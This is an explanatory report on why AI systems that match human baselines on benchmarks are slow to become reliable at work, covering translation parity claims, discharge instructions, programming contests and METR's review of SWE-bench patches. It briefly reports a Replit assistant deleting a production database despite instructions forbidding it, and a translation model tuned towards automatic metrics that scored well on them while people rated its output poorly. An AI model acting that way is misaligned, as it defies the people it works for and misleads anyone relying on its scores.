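# The lag between benchmark mastery and real-world reliability in AI systems

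## What it means to master a benchmark and to be reliable at work

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely with tests. They score a system's output on a set of tasks and compare the score with those of other systems or of people. AI systems now match or outperform trained professionals on many of these tests, but they have been slower to become reliable at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes medical systems that diagnosed some simulated cases more accurately than physicians but lacked the consistency that real clinics require. In translation, programming, radiology and law, systems also scored well first, and people could leave work to them only years later or still cannot. The length of this delay depends a good deal on how one defines mastering a benchmark and being reliable at work.

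### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. MMLU, for instance, consists of undergraduate-level multiple-choice questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and Bengio and colleagues report that leading models score above 90% on it. Because the tasks and the rule stay the same, scores can be compared from year to year. But nothing outside the fixed set affects the score, however much it matters at work.

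A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people got on a benchmark under stated conditions. A system has mastered the benchmark when it scores at or above that baseline, which can be well below full marks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people score about 73%, with a median time of about 112 seconds, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. A system that scored 75% would have mastered OSWorld but would still fail one task in four.

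The claim that an AI system "beats humans" means little unless we know which humans took the test, how long they had and what they could use. Suppose that on some test of X-ray reading, medical students score 70%, practising radiologists 82%, and panels of three radiologists who discuss each case 90%. A system that scores 84% does better than the first two groups but worse than the third. The individual radiologists might also outscore it if they had the patient's earlier scans, as they would at work. Time limits can instead favour AI systems, which can find a fact within seconds in a text that most people would need days to read.

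*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, includes a checklist for human baselines that is not specific to chemistry. Developers who cite a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a baseline should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or unfeasible and give another point of reference.

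The way a human baseline is collected can change what it means for a model to match it. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, paid people to attempt the same software-related tasks as the models. These testers succeeded on nearly all the four-second tasks but only about half of the hour-long ones. Epoch AI points out that many of these failures had causes that do not apply to a machine. Some testers lacked the expertise, and others gave up because of interruptions or boredom. The pay scheme also rewarded guessing quickly or giving up early, since a tester could move on to a task with better expected earnings. A model that matched this group on hour-long tasks would have matched people with little reason to finish, and would still fall well short of an employee.

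### Reliability as the job defines it

Bengio and colleagues call a system reliable if it consistently performs its intended function under the conditions its makers designed it for. Their definition does not set a required level of consistency, which has to come from the job. A system has deployment-grade reliability when it meets the job's standard for how frequent and how severe failures may be, under ordinary working conditions and with the human checking its users plan to do.

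These standards differ enormously. The US Federal Aviation Administration works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to a survey of safety-critical engineering cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). A tourist's menu translator can get a dish wrong every evening without much harm. Most office work has no written target for reliability. Epoch AI suggests that real tasks often need success rates of 95% or more, but concedes that the right general figure is unclear. The natural fallback is the failure rate of a competent person in the same job, though employers often do not know that either.

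A badly formatted answer and a deleted file each count as one error in an accuracy score, so severity needs separate attention. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. At least for the owner of the data, handling routine requests well doesn't make up for such a loss, however many there are.

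### Assisted and autonomous use

In assisted use, a person checks each output before it takes effect, while in autonomous use no one does. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. Their example is an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as editing files or issuing refunds. If it succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, it may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

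If a task takes 30 minutes by hand and its output takes 5 minutes to check, a worker using an assistant that gets 90% of tasks right spends 5 minutes checking each output and another 30 redoing one task in ten, an average of 8 minutes per task. Such an assistant saves time as long as checking takes less than 90% of the time needed to do the task by hand. But if the same system handles 1,000 refunds a day without review, 100 customers a day get the wrong result. Rabanser and colleagues say AI coding assistants have been widely adopted despite their imperfect reliability because people review their output.

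This calculation optimistically assumes that the reviewer catches every error. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output without enough scrutiny, is a known hazard, and AI systems often present their mistakes fluently and confidently. A reviewer who catches eight in ten errors still lets through mistakes in 2% of the tasks. The reliability of assisted use therefore depends on both the system and the reviewer. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people performed with it.

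Calibration, the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, could reduce the work of checking. A reviewer might accept outputs with 99% confidence without checking them and study those with 60%. Each output accepted without checking then counts as autonomous use and has to meet the autonomous standard.

### The three dates

Three dates fix the length of a lag:

- The **mastery date** is when a system first matched the human baseline.
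- The **field-evidence date** is when a study in real conditions first showed that a system met the job's standard.
- The **unsupervised-use date** is when a system came into routine use without a person checking each output.

The lag is the time from the mastery date to either of the other two. If the end date has not come, the lag is open and only its minimum length is known. For example, if systems in a field passed the human baseline at the end of 2018 and there is still no field evidence in December 2026, the open lag is eight years so far. Comparisons between fields have to include open lags, because counting only the lags that have ended makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. A weak human baseline also lengthens the lag, because it makes the mastery date earlier without any change in the technology.

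Organisations sometimes stop having people check a system's work before anyone has shown that it is reliable without those checks. For example, a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Rabanser and colleagues list it among failures of systems that had looked capable in internal assessments. Unsupervised use proves that somebody accepted the risk, but it does not prove that the system met a standard.

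A dependable system can also go unused. The law may require a human signature, an insurer may pay only for a human's reading of a scan, or professionals may prefer their existing habits. Bengio and colleagues say that cost, organisational friction and the work of fitting AI into existing systems may slow adoption even if capabilities advance quickly. Epoch AI cites a 2025 survey in which 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said AI tools were not helpful, required or used in their jobs, while 12% gave distrust as the reason. The more common answer is ambiguous, since a tool can be unhelpful because it makes mistakes.

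A model can write a reasonable email faster than any person, as Epoch AI observes, but it lacks information such as whether its user wants the job being offered or what two colleagues agreed in conversation last week. Supplying that information would require new recording systems and raise privacy questions that improving the model's writing would not resolve.

For judging reliability, then, the field-evidence date is the better end point. The unsupervised-use date measures adoption, with reliability as one influence among several.

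### How errors add up over a long task

Many benchmark questions require a single answer, while a job involves a series of steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If a task requires all *n* steps to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing the task is *p*ⁿ.

If each step of a 20-step task succeeds independently 95% of the time, the chance of completing the task is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of completion drops below 50% at the fourteenth step. Completing all 20 steps 90% of the time requires a success rate per step of 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5%, so the error rate per step has to fall from 5% to roughly 0.5%. On a benchmark made of single steps, this tenfold reduction in errors would appear as a rise from 95 to 99.5, which might look like a minor improvement on a problem already solved. The same multiplication gives pass^k, the chance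 that all *k* attempts at one task succeed, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one does.

METR's measurements of real systems show something close to this. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the time people need for a task. In early 2025 the best model in the study reached 50% success on software tasks of about an hour, but 80% only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Epoch AI extended the curve and found that 99% success would require tasks of under a minute, though METR considers such extreme estimates unreliable because there is too little data. The simple formula gives similar numbers. If a constant risk of failure per minute allows 50% success over an hour, it allows 80% over about 19 minutes and 99% over about 52 seconds.

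According to Bengio and colleagues, by late 2025 the best systems could complete tasks just over two hours long with a 50% success rate, and tasks 25 minutes long with an 80% success rate. Newer models have gone well beyond both. Task lengths grew quickly, but the drop in length from the 50% threshold to the 80% threshold did not shrink.

The assumption that steps fail independently is convenient but usually false. Suppose a system gets every step right on nine tasks out of ten, but misreads the tenth and gets each step right only half the time. Its average success per step is again 95%, yet it completes about 90% of its 20-step tasks, compared with 36% if errors were independent. For the same average success per step, correlated errors like these raise the completion rate and concentrate failures in certain tasks. This helps if someone can recognise those tasks beforehand and give them to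 a person. If no one can, a second attempt will probably fail as the first did, and a second AI system may be a poor check on the first. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same underlying model may fail together, but note that evidence from deployed systems is still limited.

Correcting errors along the way also raises the completion rate. If a check after each step catches nine in ten errors, and someone corrects them before the next step begins, success per step rises from 95% to 99.5%, and completion of the 20-step task rises from 36% to about 90%. If the check catches only half the errors, completion rises to about 60%. People also make mistakes, and they get through long jobs in much the same way, by rereading and testing as they go. This works only if someone notices the mistake in time and can undo it, which is true of a draft contract but often not of a payment. In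 the evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, recovering from basic errors in long workflows was still one of the weak points of AI systems.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues also give the current official definition of the whole problem, which they call the "evaluation gap": a system's results in tests before its release do "not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Over 100 experts contributed to their assessment, which covers evidence up to December 2025, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

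Bengio and colleagues see three limitations of testing behind the gap. Many benchmarks lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. For example, a model can use a shortcut to pick the right option in a multiple-choice question. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, also makes a test less valid, since the model can recall an answer without being able to work it out. Most developers neither track nor disclose contamination.

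A benchmark score alone may also be a poor predictor of later performance in use. How well it predicts that performance is called its predictive validity. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

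The third limitation is that nobody can foresee every way a system will fail. A common cause of unexpected failures is distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to train or test a system and those it handles in use. The usual precaution is external validation, or testing the system on data from places that supplied none of its training data. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) describe a widely deployed model from the health-records company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had done well in internal validation but missed 67% of cases.

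Mondal and Bhardwaj assemble 28 deployment cases from education, health care, software and law, and conclude that the gap is systematic. The cases are good evidence that the gap occurs in very different kinds of work, but they cannot show how often it occurs, because they all illustrate failures and there is no matching count of benchmarks that predicted well. The official formulation is also limited, because it concerns prediction at a single moment and does not specify the length of the delay. It does allow for tests that understate a model's ability as well as tests that overstate it, so a low score does not guarantee low risk.

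### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have used several methods to study how benchmark scores carry over to work. Experts can re-grade outputs that an automatic metric or lay graders approved, to check whether a claim of mastery meets professional standards. Repeated runs of the same task show how often a system fails at something it has already done correctly, which a single run cannot show. Tests at new sites measure whether accuracy holds up outside the places that supplied the training data, though they usually use stored records and nobody acts on the output. Tests based on samples of paid work bring the tasks and grading closer to what a client would accept. Randomised trials assign people to work with or without AI, so they can separate the tool's effect from the skill of those who choose to use it, but newer models have often replaced the ones tested by the time results appear. Usage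 records cover ordinary conditions at full scale, including failures that nobody thought to test for, but they come only from places that had already adopted the system, and they reflect the combined performance of the system and its safeguards.

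## Translation: experts re-examine claims of human parity

In March 2018 a team at Microsoft reported that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. The team published the translations and ratings behind the claim, so other researchers could check it. By the end of the year, two other groups had shown the same translations to professionals, who preferred the human versions.

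### The claim of 2018

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, took their test from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition between translation systems. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence with one English version and used a slider to rate, from 0 to 100, how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The team discarded the scores of workers who failed to notice deliberately damaged translations. The best version of Microsoft's system averaged 69.0, compared with 68.5 for a translation that professionals had made from scratch.

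Hassan and colleagues defined "human parity" as the absence of a significant difference between the scores for human and machine translations. This standard is weaker than it sounds, since a test with few ratings can easily miss a real difference. Medical researchers who want to show that a cheap treatment is as good as an expensive one usually run a non-inferiority test, in which they fix in advance the largest shortfall they would accept and then have to show that the true shortfall is smaller. The Microsoft team set no such margin. It collected many ratings, at least 1,827 per system, but they all came from one sample of sentences that the workers rated three times. On three other samples, the human translation scored 0.4, 1.4 and 2.1 points above the best machine version. Each difference counted as parity because it was too small to be significant by itself, even though the human translation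 scored higher on all three samples.

The claim also depended on which human translation served as the baseline. WMT's official English version of the 2017 test averaged only 62.1. Hassan and colleagues already knew it contained errors, and had noticed that the crowd workers who write such references often start from machine translation. The winning system in the 2017 competition, from the Chinese company Sogou, scored 62.3, so the mastery date would have been a year earlier with the official version as the baseline. The public also couldn't use anything as good as the system that reached parity, which combined several research models. The online services that Microsoft and Google offered in October 2017 averaged 56.0 and 54.1.

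The team pointed out that parity did not mean the translations were free of mistakes. Of 500 sentences it checked from its best system, 7.6% contained wrong words, 6.3% were ungrammatical and 5.5% had words missing. If omissions occurred independently, about two in three 20-sentence articles would have at least one. The team did not do the same count for the human translation, so we can't tell from these figures whether a professional would have left out as much.

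### What professional translators saw

The re-examinations attributed the finding of parity to three features of the test: the raters were not professional translators, they judged sentences without the surrounding article, and half of the Chinese text had been translated from English.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, concentrated on the missing context. They took Microsoft's best machine output and the professional translation it had tied with, and hired translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience to choose between them. The translators compared single sentences in random order and also whole articles, which were about eight sentences long. Four of them saw the Chinese and judged which version expressed its meaning better. Another four saw only the English and judged which version was better written. Leaving out ties, they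 preferred the human version this often:

| Question | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Which version conveys the meaning better? | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Which version is better English? | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

The 46% is not significantly different from half, so it reproduces Microsoft's tie, even though these raters were professionals and all the articles had been written in Chinese. When judging meaning, then, the raters saw a difference only when they read whole articles. In one six-sentence story about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice that the name keeps changing. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it had no way of keeping the name consistent.

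When professionals rated the English, they preferred the human version even in single sentences. This suggests that the tie also arose partly because Microsoft's slider measured only accuracy of meaning.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) identified the problem with the source text. Half of the test's 2,001 Chinese sentences were originally English news, which the WMT organisers had translated into Chinese so that they could use the same material in both directions. Translators tend to simplify and choose conventional wording, which makes the resulting text, known as translationese, easier to translate again. The sentences originally written in Chinese had a 13% more varied vocabulary than the translated ones, on a standard measure.

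Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank human, Microsoft and Google translations of 49 articles, with the neighbouring sentences in view. They converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method that rates competitors by which opponents they beat. For articles originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. For articles originally written in English, Microsoft's scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, but the difference was not significant. The group also reanalysed Microsoft's own crowd ratings, keeping only the sentences originally written in Chinese, and again found the human translation significantly better. This result is the most damaging to the original claim because it did not depend on new raters or added context.

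On the articles written in Chinese, the two professionals saw a wide gap between human and machine translations (2.25 against 1.20), while the researchers saw a small one (1.32 against 0.94) that was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did (0.25 against 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though even 0.25 is low. Experts often disagree about which of two good translations is better, so a study with two experts can more safely show a large difference than rule out a small one.

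### The claims of 2019

WMT responded by changing its test. In 2019 it used only text originally written in the source language and showed raters the sentences in their original order, though still one at a time. Crowd workers gave about two thirds of the ratings and machine translation researchers gave the rest. By these ratings, a system from Facebook beat the human translation from English to German and matched it from English to Russian and from German to English.

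In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) had translators and non-translators compare human and machine translations side by side for 20 articles in each direction, with the full source article available. The results contradicted the Russian claim. Translators preferred the human version 42% of the time and the machine version 34%, and called the rest ties.

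The German-to-English claim did not hold up either. WMT's raters had judged the machine translation and a human translation by comparing each with a second human translation, the reference, without looking at the German. The machine's wording happened to be much closer to the reference than the other human translation was. When Toral had two translators compare all three directly, they rated the machine level with the reference but clearly below the other human translation, which they also preferred to the reference. The same output could therefore reach parity or miss it, depending on which professional's translation it was compared with. The one non-translator in this part of the study preferred the machine to the better human translation by 66% to 19%.

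For English to German, Toral found support for parity but not for the claim that the machine was better than people. Translators preferred the human version 36.9% of the time and the machine's 34.9%, and the two translators leaned in opposite directions. The test used 302 sentences and two professionals, so it could have missed a modest human advantage. Even so, this is the only one of the parity claims from 2018 and 2019 that Toral found to hold up.

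### Harder tests in 2025

By 2025, translation systems had become so good that ordinary news text no longer separated them well. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers made the competition harder. They used a model to predict from the source text alone how well each paragraph would be translated, averaged the predictions for each document, and kept the documents with the lowest averages. People then removed any that were merely garbled. The organisers used this difficulty sampling for news, social media and speech, but not for fiction, because they had too little of it to choose from. All texts were originals in the source language, and raters saw them as documents. For most languages, the raters marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100.

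The scores are for hard text, so a company that mostly translates routine notices would have to reweight them to fit its own documents. They also vary with the kind of text. From English to Estonian, the top system scored 96.8 on fiction but 71.0 on speech, where it worked from automatic transcripts that contained errors. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that fiction scored well partly because an error count does not capture an author's voice.

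The organisers sorted translations into clusters with significantly different scores. Human translations were in the top cluster for only 6 of the 15 language pairs that included them, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top cluster for 14 of 16 pairs. A year earlier, human translations were in the top cluster for 7 of 11 pairs, according to *Findings of the WMT2024 General MT Task* (2024), though the set of languages was different.

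The same competition showed that automatic scores can differ widely from human ratings. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, yet human raters placed it much lower in many of them. From English to Icelandic it scored 63.2, against 87.5 for the human translation. From English to Egyptian Arabic it scored 3.2 out of 100, against 78.5. Its developers had trained it with automatic quality scores closely related to the ones behind the ranking, so it had in part learned to produce translations that those metrics rate highly. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores might favour systems that use such scores to pick their output. Another likely cause of the Arabic result is that many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that metrics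 would miss if they ignore which language the user asked for.

Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best of the smaller, openly released models in 10 language pairs. But anyone who chose it for Egyptian customers because it led the table would have found it close to useless.

### Better machines or weaker references

If human translations lose in 9 of 15 language pairs, either machines have overtaken professionals in those languages or the human translations were not very good. (The raters could also be wrong, as in 2018.)

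There is reason to doubt the quality of the references. Different sponsors paid different agencies for them, and Kocmi and colleagues note that they may not have had the revision that a sworn translation or a published novel would get. The English-to-Russian reference scored 70.5, well below Gemini's 83.4, and had the lowest marks of any reference in a separate automatic check. But that check is weak evidence, because the Icelandic reference had the second-lowest marks and still beat every machine by about ten points when people judged it.

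There is at least as much reason to doubt the raters. Kocmi and colleagues call their annotators professional, but the group was mixed. For six of the language pairs with a human reference, the raters were professional translators or, in two cases, translators and linguists working for Microsoft. For the other nine, they were paid crowd workers or a university group that included students. Human translations reached the top cluster in five of the first six pairs and in one of the other nine. This is what one would expect if non-translators still overlook what professionals notice. It is far from proof, because the type of rater varied with the language. Translators judged Japanese, Korean, Estonian and Icelandic, while the others judged mostly Slavic languages. The sponsors who hired translators as raters may also have paid for better reference translations.

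A second look at the Serbian results helps to separate these possibilities. A machine translation researcher with experience of human translation found that the official raters had missed non-existent words, marked correct passages as wrong, and penalised some systems heavily for using the Latin alphabet, which Serbians use alongside Cyrillic. The researcher re-annotated 40 documents and gave credit for especially idiomatic passages. On this combined measure, the human translation rose from sixth to third. Gemini was first and clearly ahead of the human translation in both rounds, though the new ratings narrowed its lead.

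The strongest case for machine superiority is English to Chinese, where ten systems had higher average scores than the human reference even though the raters were Microsoft's translators and linguists. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), which re-graded output from the 2024 competition, also found that machines had overtaken the human reference on accuracy. But its rankings changed with the evaluation method. WMT's own scores put seven of the eight systems in the sample in a single group, while a new rating method separated all eight on one measure. A method too coarse to detect a difference can therefore produce a finding of parity, as can too few ratings.

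The evidence suggests that in several widely used languages, the best systems now translate better than the ordinary agency work that WMT's sponsors buy. It is less clear whether they also beat translations that a second professional has carefully revised, which is the relevant standard for contracts or books. In other languages, a system can outscore the human translation and still be too poor to rely on. From English to Maasai, a language of Kenya, Gemini scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6, but Kocmi and colleagues judge the translations largely unusable. The professionals' low score suggests that the references or the ratings were also flawed.

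WMT (2026) planned to have raters compare translations directly, have people judge nearly every system, and publish no preliminary automatic ranking, which would prevent a false lead like Shy-hunyuan-MT's. But the 2026 competition makes comparison with unaided people even harder, because WMT encouraged translators to edit machine output rather than translate from scratch and left many language pairs without a human reference. For the related task of scoring translations automatically, WMT states that any references will be machine output, either edited by people or selected and reviewed by software.

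Many translators now edit machine translations. In an automatic ranking of the 2026 translations in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), human-edited machine translation had an average rank of 1.3, ahead of every system, while translations that people made from scratch averaged 13.3. In Microsoft's 2018 study, edited output from Google Translate scored slightly lower than human translation from scratch, at 67.3 against 68.5. The change may mean that editing a good machine draft now produces better translations than working alone, or that the automatic metric favours text that began as machine output. Only human judgements can decide between these explanations.

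### Hospital discharge instructions

Hospital discharge instructions tell families which medicines to give, how much, and when to come back. A news translation with one wrong word in fifty sentences is good work, but a single wrong word in translated discharge instructions may change the dose of a medicine.

*Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (Brewster et al., 2024) compared the two tools with professional translators on instructions for children's families. The machine translations came close to professional quality in Spanish and Portuguese, but in Haitian Creole they contained more clinically significant errors than the professional ones. This fits the pattern Hassan and colleagues described in 2018, that quality varies more or less directly with the amount of training data. A hospital that tested a tool only in Spanish and then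 offered it to all its patients would be relying on evidence from a language the tool translates well.

Checking the output is also harder in translation than in most office work. A programmer can read the code an assistant writes, but a nurse who needs a machine to write Haitian Creole usually cannot read the result. The parents who can read it may not know what the English said, so neither they nor the nurse can catch a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. Someone who knows both languages has to do that, and the hospital turned to the machine because such people are scarce or slow to reach.

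US health programmes that receive federal money may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the output if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, technical or non-literal language. This requirement comes from a 2024 regulation under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in those programmes. Discharge instructions will nearly always meet at least one of the conditions for review. The rule makes no exception for languages that machines translate well, so the law will still require human review however good machine translation becomes.

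### The dates by language and use

The mastery date differs by years between language pairs, and some dates are more certain than others, depending on who judged the translations.

| Translation | Mastery date | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 2019 | Translators and non-translators |
| Chinese to English, news | Claimed for 2018, but the claim failed | Crowd workers, then professional translators |
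| English to Chinese, mixed texts | 2025 at the latest | Translators and linguists |
| English to Russian and Ukrainian, mixed texts | 2025 at the latest, if the ratings are sound | Paid crowd workers |
| English to Czech, mixed texts | 2025 at the latest, if the ratings are sound | Linguists, researchers and students |
| English to Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, mixed texts | Not reached by 2025 | Mostly professional translators |

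None of these comparisons provides a field-evidence date. The raters judged texts that nobody was depending on, and no client or patient had set a limit on how many serious errors were acceptable. The comparison of discharge instructions comes closer because it graded errors by their clinical importance, but it examined only the translations, not what families did with them. English to German has the earliest mastery date that survived scrutiny, so on the evidence of these tests, its lag has lasted about seven years and has not ended.

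The date at which machine translation enters unsupervised use depends much more on what it is used for than on the language. Millions of people were already reading unchecked machine translations on websites and phones in 2018, when Hassan and colleagues published their claim of human parity and the public translation services scored more than 12 points below a professional. For casual reading, then, unsupervised use came before mastery. For discharge instructions in US hospitals, unsupervised use is not yet lawful in any language, including Spanish.

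## Software: maintainers review code that passed its tests

Translation scores depend on who judges the output, but a computer can score programming tests by running the program and checking its answers. AI systems have done extremely well on such tests, both in contests and on repairs to real software. But when METR showed some of these repairs to maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, the maintainers rejected more than half of those that had passed every test.

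### Programming contests

Entrants in a programming contest write short programs to solve puzzles, and the judges' computer runs each program on inputs the entrants cannot see. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2022) estimated that its AlphaCode system would rank within the top 54% of participants on the contest site Codeforces, slightly below the middle. AlphaCode generated a very large number of candidate programs for each puzzle and filtered them down to a few.

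At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students, an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*. It had the same time limit and 50-submission cap as the students. The olympiad's official statistics list 28 gold medals, so sixth place was well within the gold range.

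At the September 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a competition for university teams, the best of 139 teams solved 11 of the 12 problems, according to the results archive CPHOF. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, including one that no team solved, and would have come second. OpenAI's system solved all 12. An OpenAI researcher, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), said that it solved 11 on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth.

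People and machines worked under different conditions. Google's system ran several agents that proposed solutions, tested them and built on each other's attempts, while a human team shares one computer. A commenter in a Codeforces thread started by jonathanirvings noticed the organisers' remark that OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct, but did not examine the system that wrote them. These are fair objections to ranking AI systems against human teams, but they hardly affect the conclusion that AI systems can now solve problems of this difficulty.

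Contest problems leave out most of what makes ordinary programming hard. A working programmer usually has to fit changes into code that other people wrote, rather than start with an empty file. A request at work may be only two sentences long and omit requirements that a contest problem would list. A colleague who asks for a fix to a broken export button probably won't mention that the project already has a function for splitting large files, or that other companies' software depends on the current file format. Code at work may also need changes for years, often by someone who never met its author, while nobody needs to read a contest program again after the judges accept it.

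### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, introduced tasks set in existing codebases, drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request, with the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed change that maintainers review before merging it into the project's main code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark works. A model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of edits to that code. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. One group fails on the original code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other group, which passes both before and after the fix, checks that the patch has not broken anything else. The model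 gets credit only if every test passes.

Some of the original tasks were unfair or impossible, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers of AI models soon adopted it as the standard measure of programming ability. The best score rose from 80.9% in early 2026 to 95.0% by June, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to leaderboards collected by the agency Digital Applied (2026).

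The 95% has no human baseline. The original programmers' patches can't serve as one, because the tests came with those patches and they are guaranteed to pass. The tests also check only what the code does. A patch that behaves correctly passes even if it copies 200 lines instead of calling an existing function, and the next person to change that code will have to change it in two places.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

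In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that the automated grader had passed. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI patches covering 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

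Reviewers are inconsistent, and a strict maintainer might reject good human work too, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but they rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable. This suggests that many rejections were over finishing touches on which maintainers differ.

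To allow for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests. METR reports an average gap between test scores and merge rates of 35 percentage points before the adjustment and 24 after it. These gaps imply that the five models passed the tests on about 58% of issues on average, and that the maintainers would have merged their patches for about 23%, which the adjustment raises to 34%. The maintainers therefore accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

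The adjustment is rough, partly because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true human acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches already in their projects, which would make the human rate too high and the adjusted AI scores too low.

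The study counts every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would have rejected. METR checked this on a sample of failed patches covering 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. If the true rate were one in ten, which the sample is too small to rule out, the gap would shrink from 24 points to about 18. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but none of these corrections comes close to removing it. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

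The evidence supports the existence of a gap, but there is almost no evidence on whether it is growing or shrinking. Across all five models, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates (standard error 5.5). When METR counted only the models that had led the field at their release, which left out GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is indistinguishable from zero. In scikit-learn, the gap seemed to be narrowing.

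METR asked the maintainers to give one main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not properly solve the issue, some solved it but broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not properly solve the issue. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models. A low merge rate can therefore mean that the tests missed bugs or that correct patches were untidy, and only the bugs would matter to someone writing a script to use once.

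To check whether maintainers' minor complaints explained the result, METR also counted as a success any patch that passed the tests and that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches reached that level. The models' scores were still roughly half their scores on the tests alone, so minor complaints can't account for most of the gap.

The difference looks larger when measured by task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of passing the tests on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but it had a 50% chance of maintainers accepting its code only on tasks that take about 8 minutes. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are too similar in length for either figure to be precise, but METR considers it well supported that the tests greatly overstate the length of task the model can complete.

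METR does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. In some ways the study was lenient towards the models, since METR told the maintainers not to demand new tests with each patch, as they otherwise might. It was also somewhat artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks.

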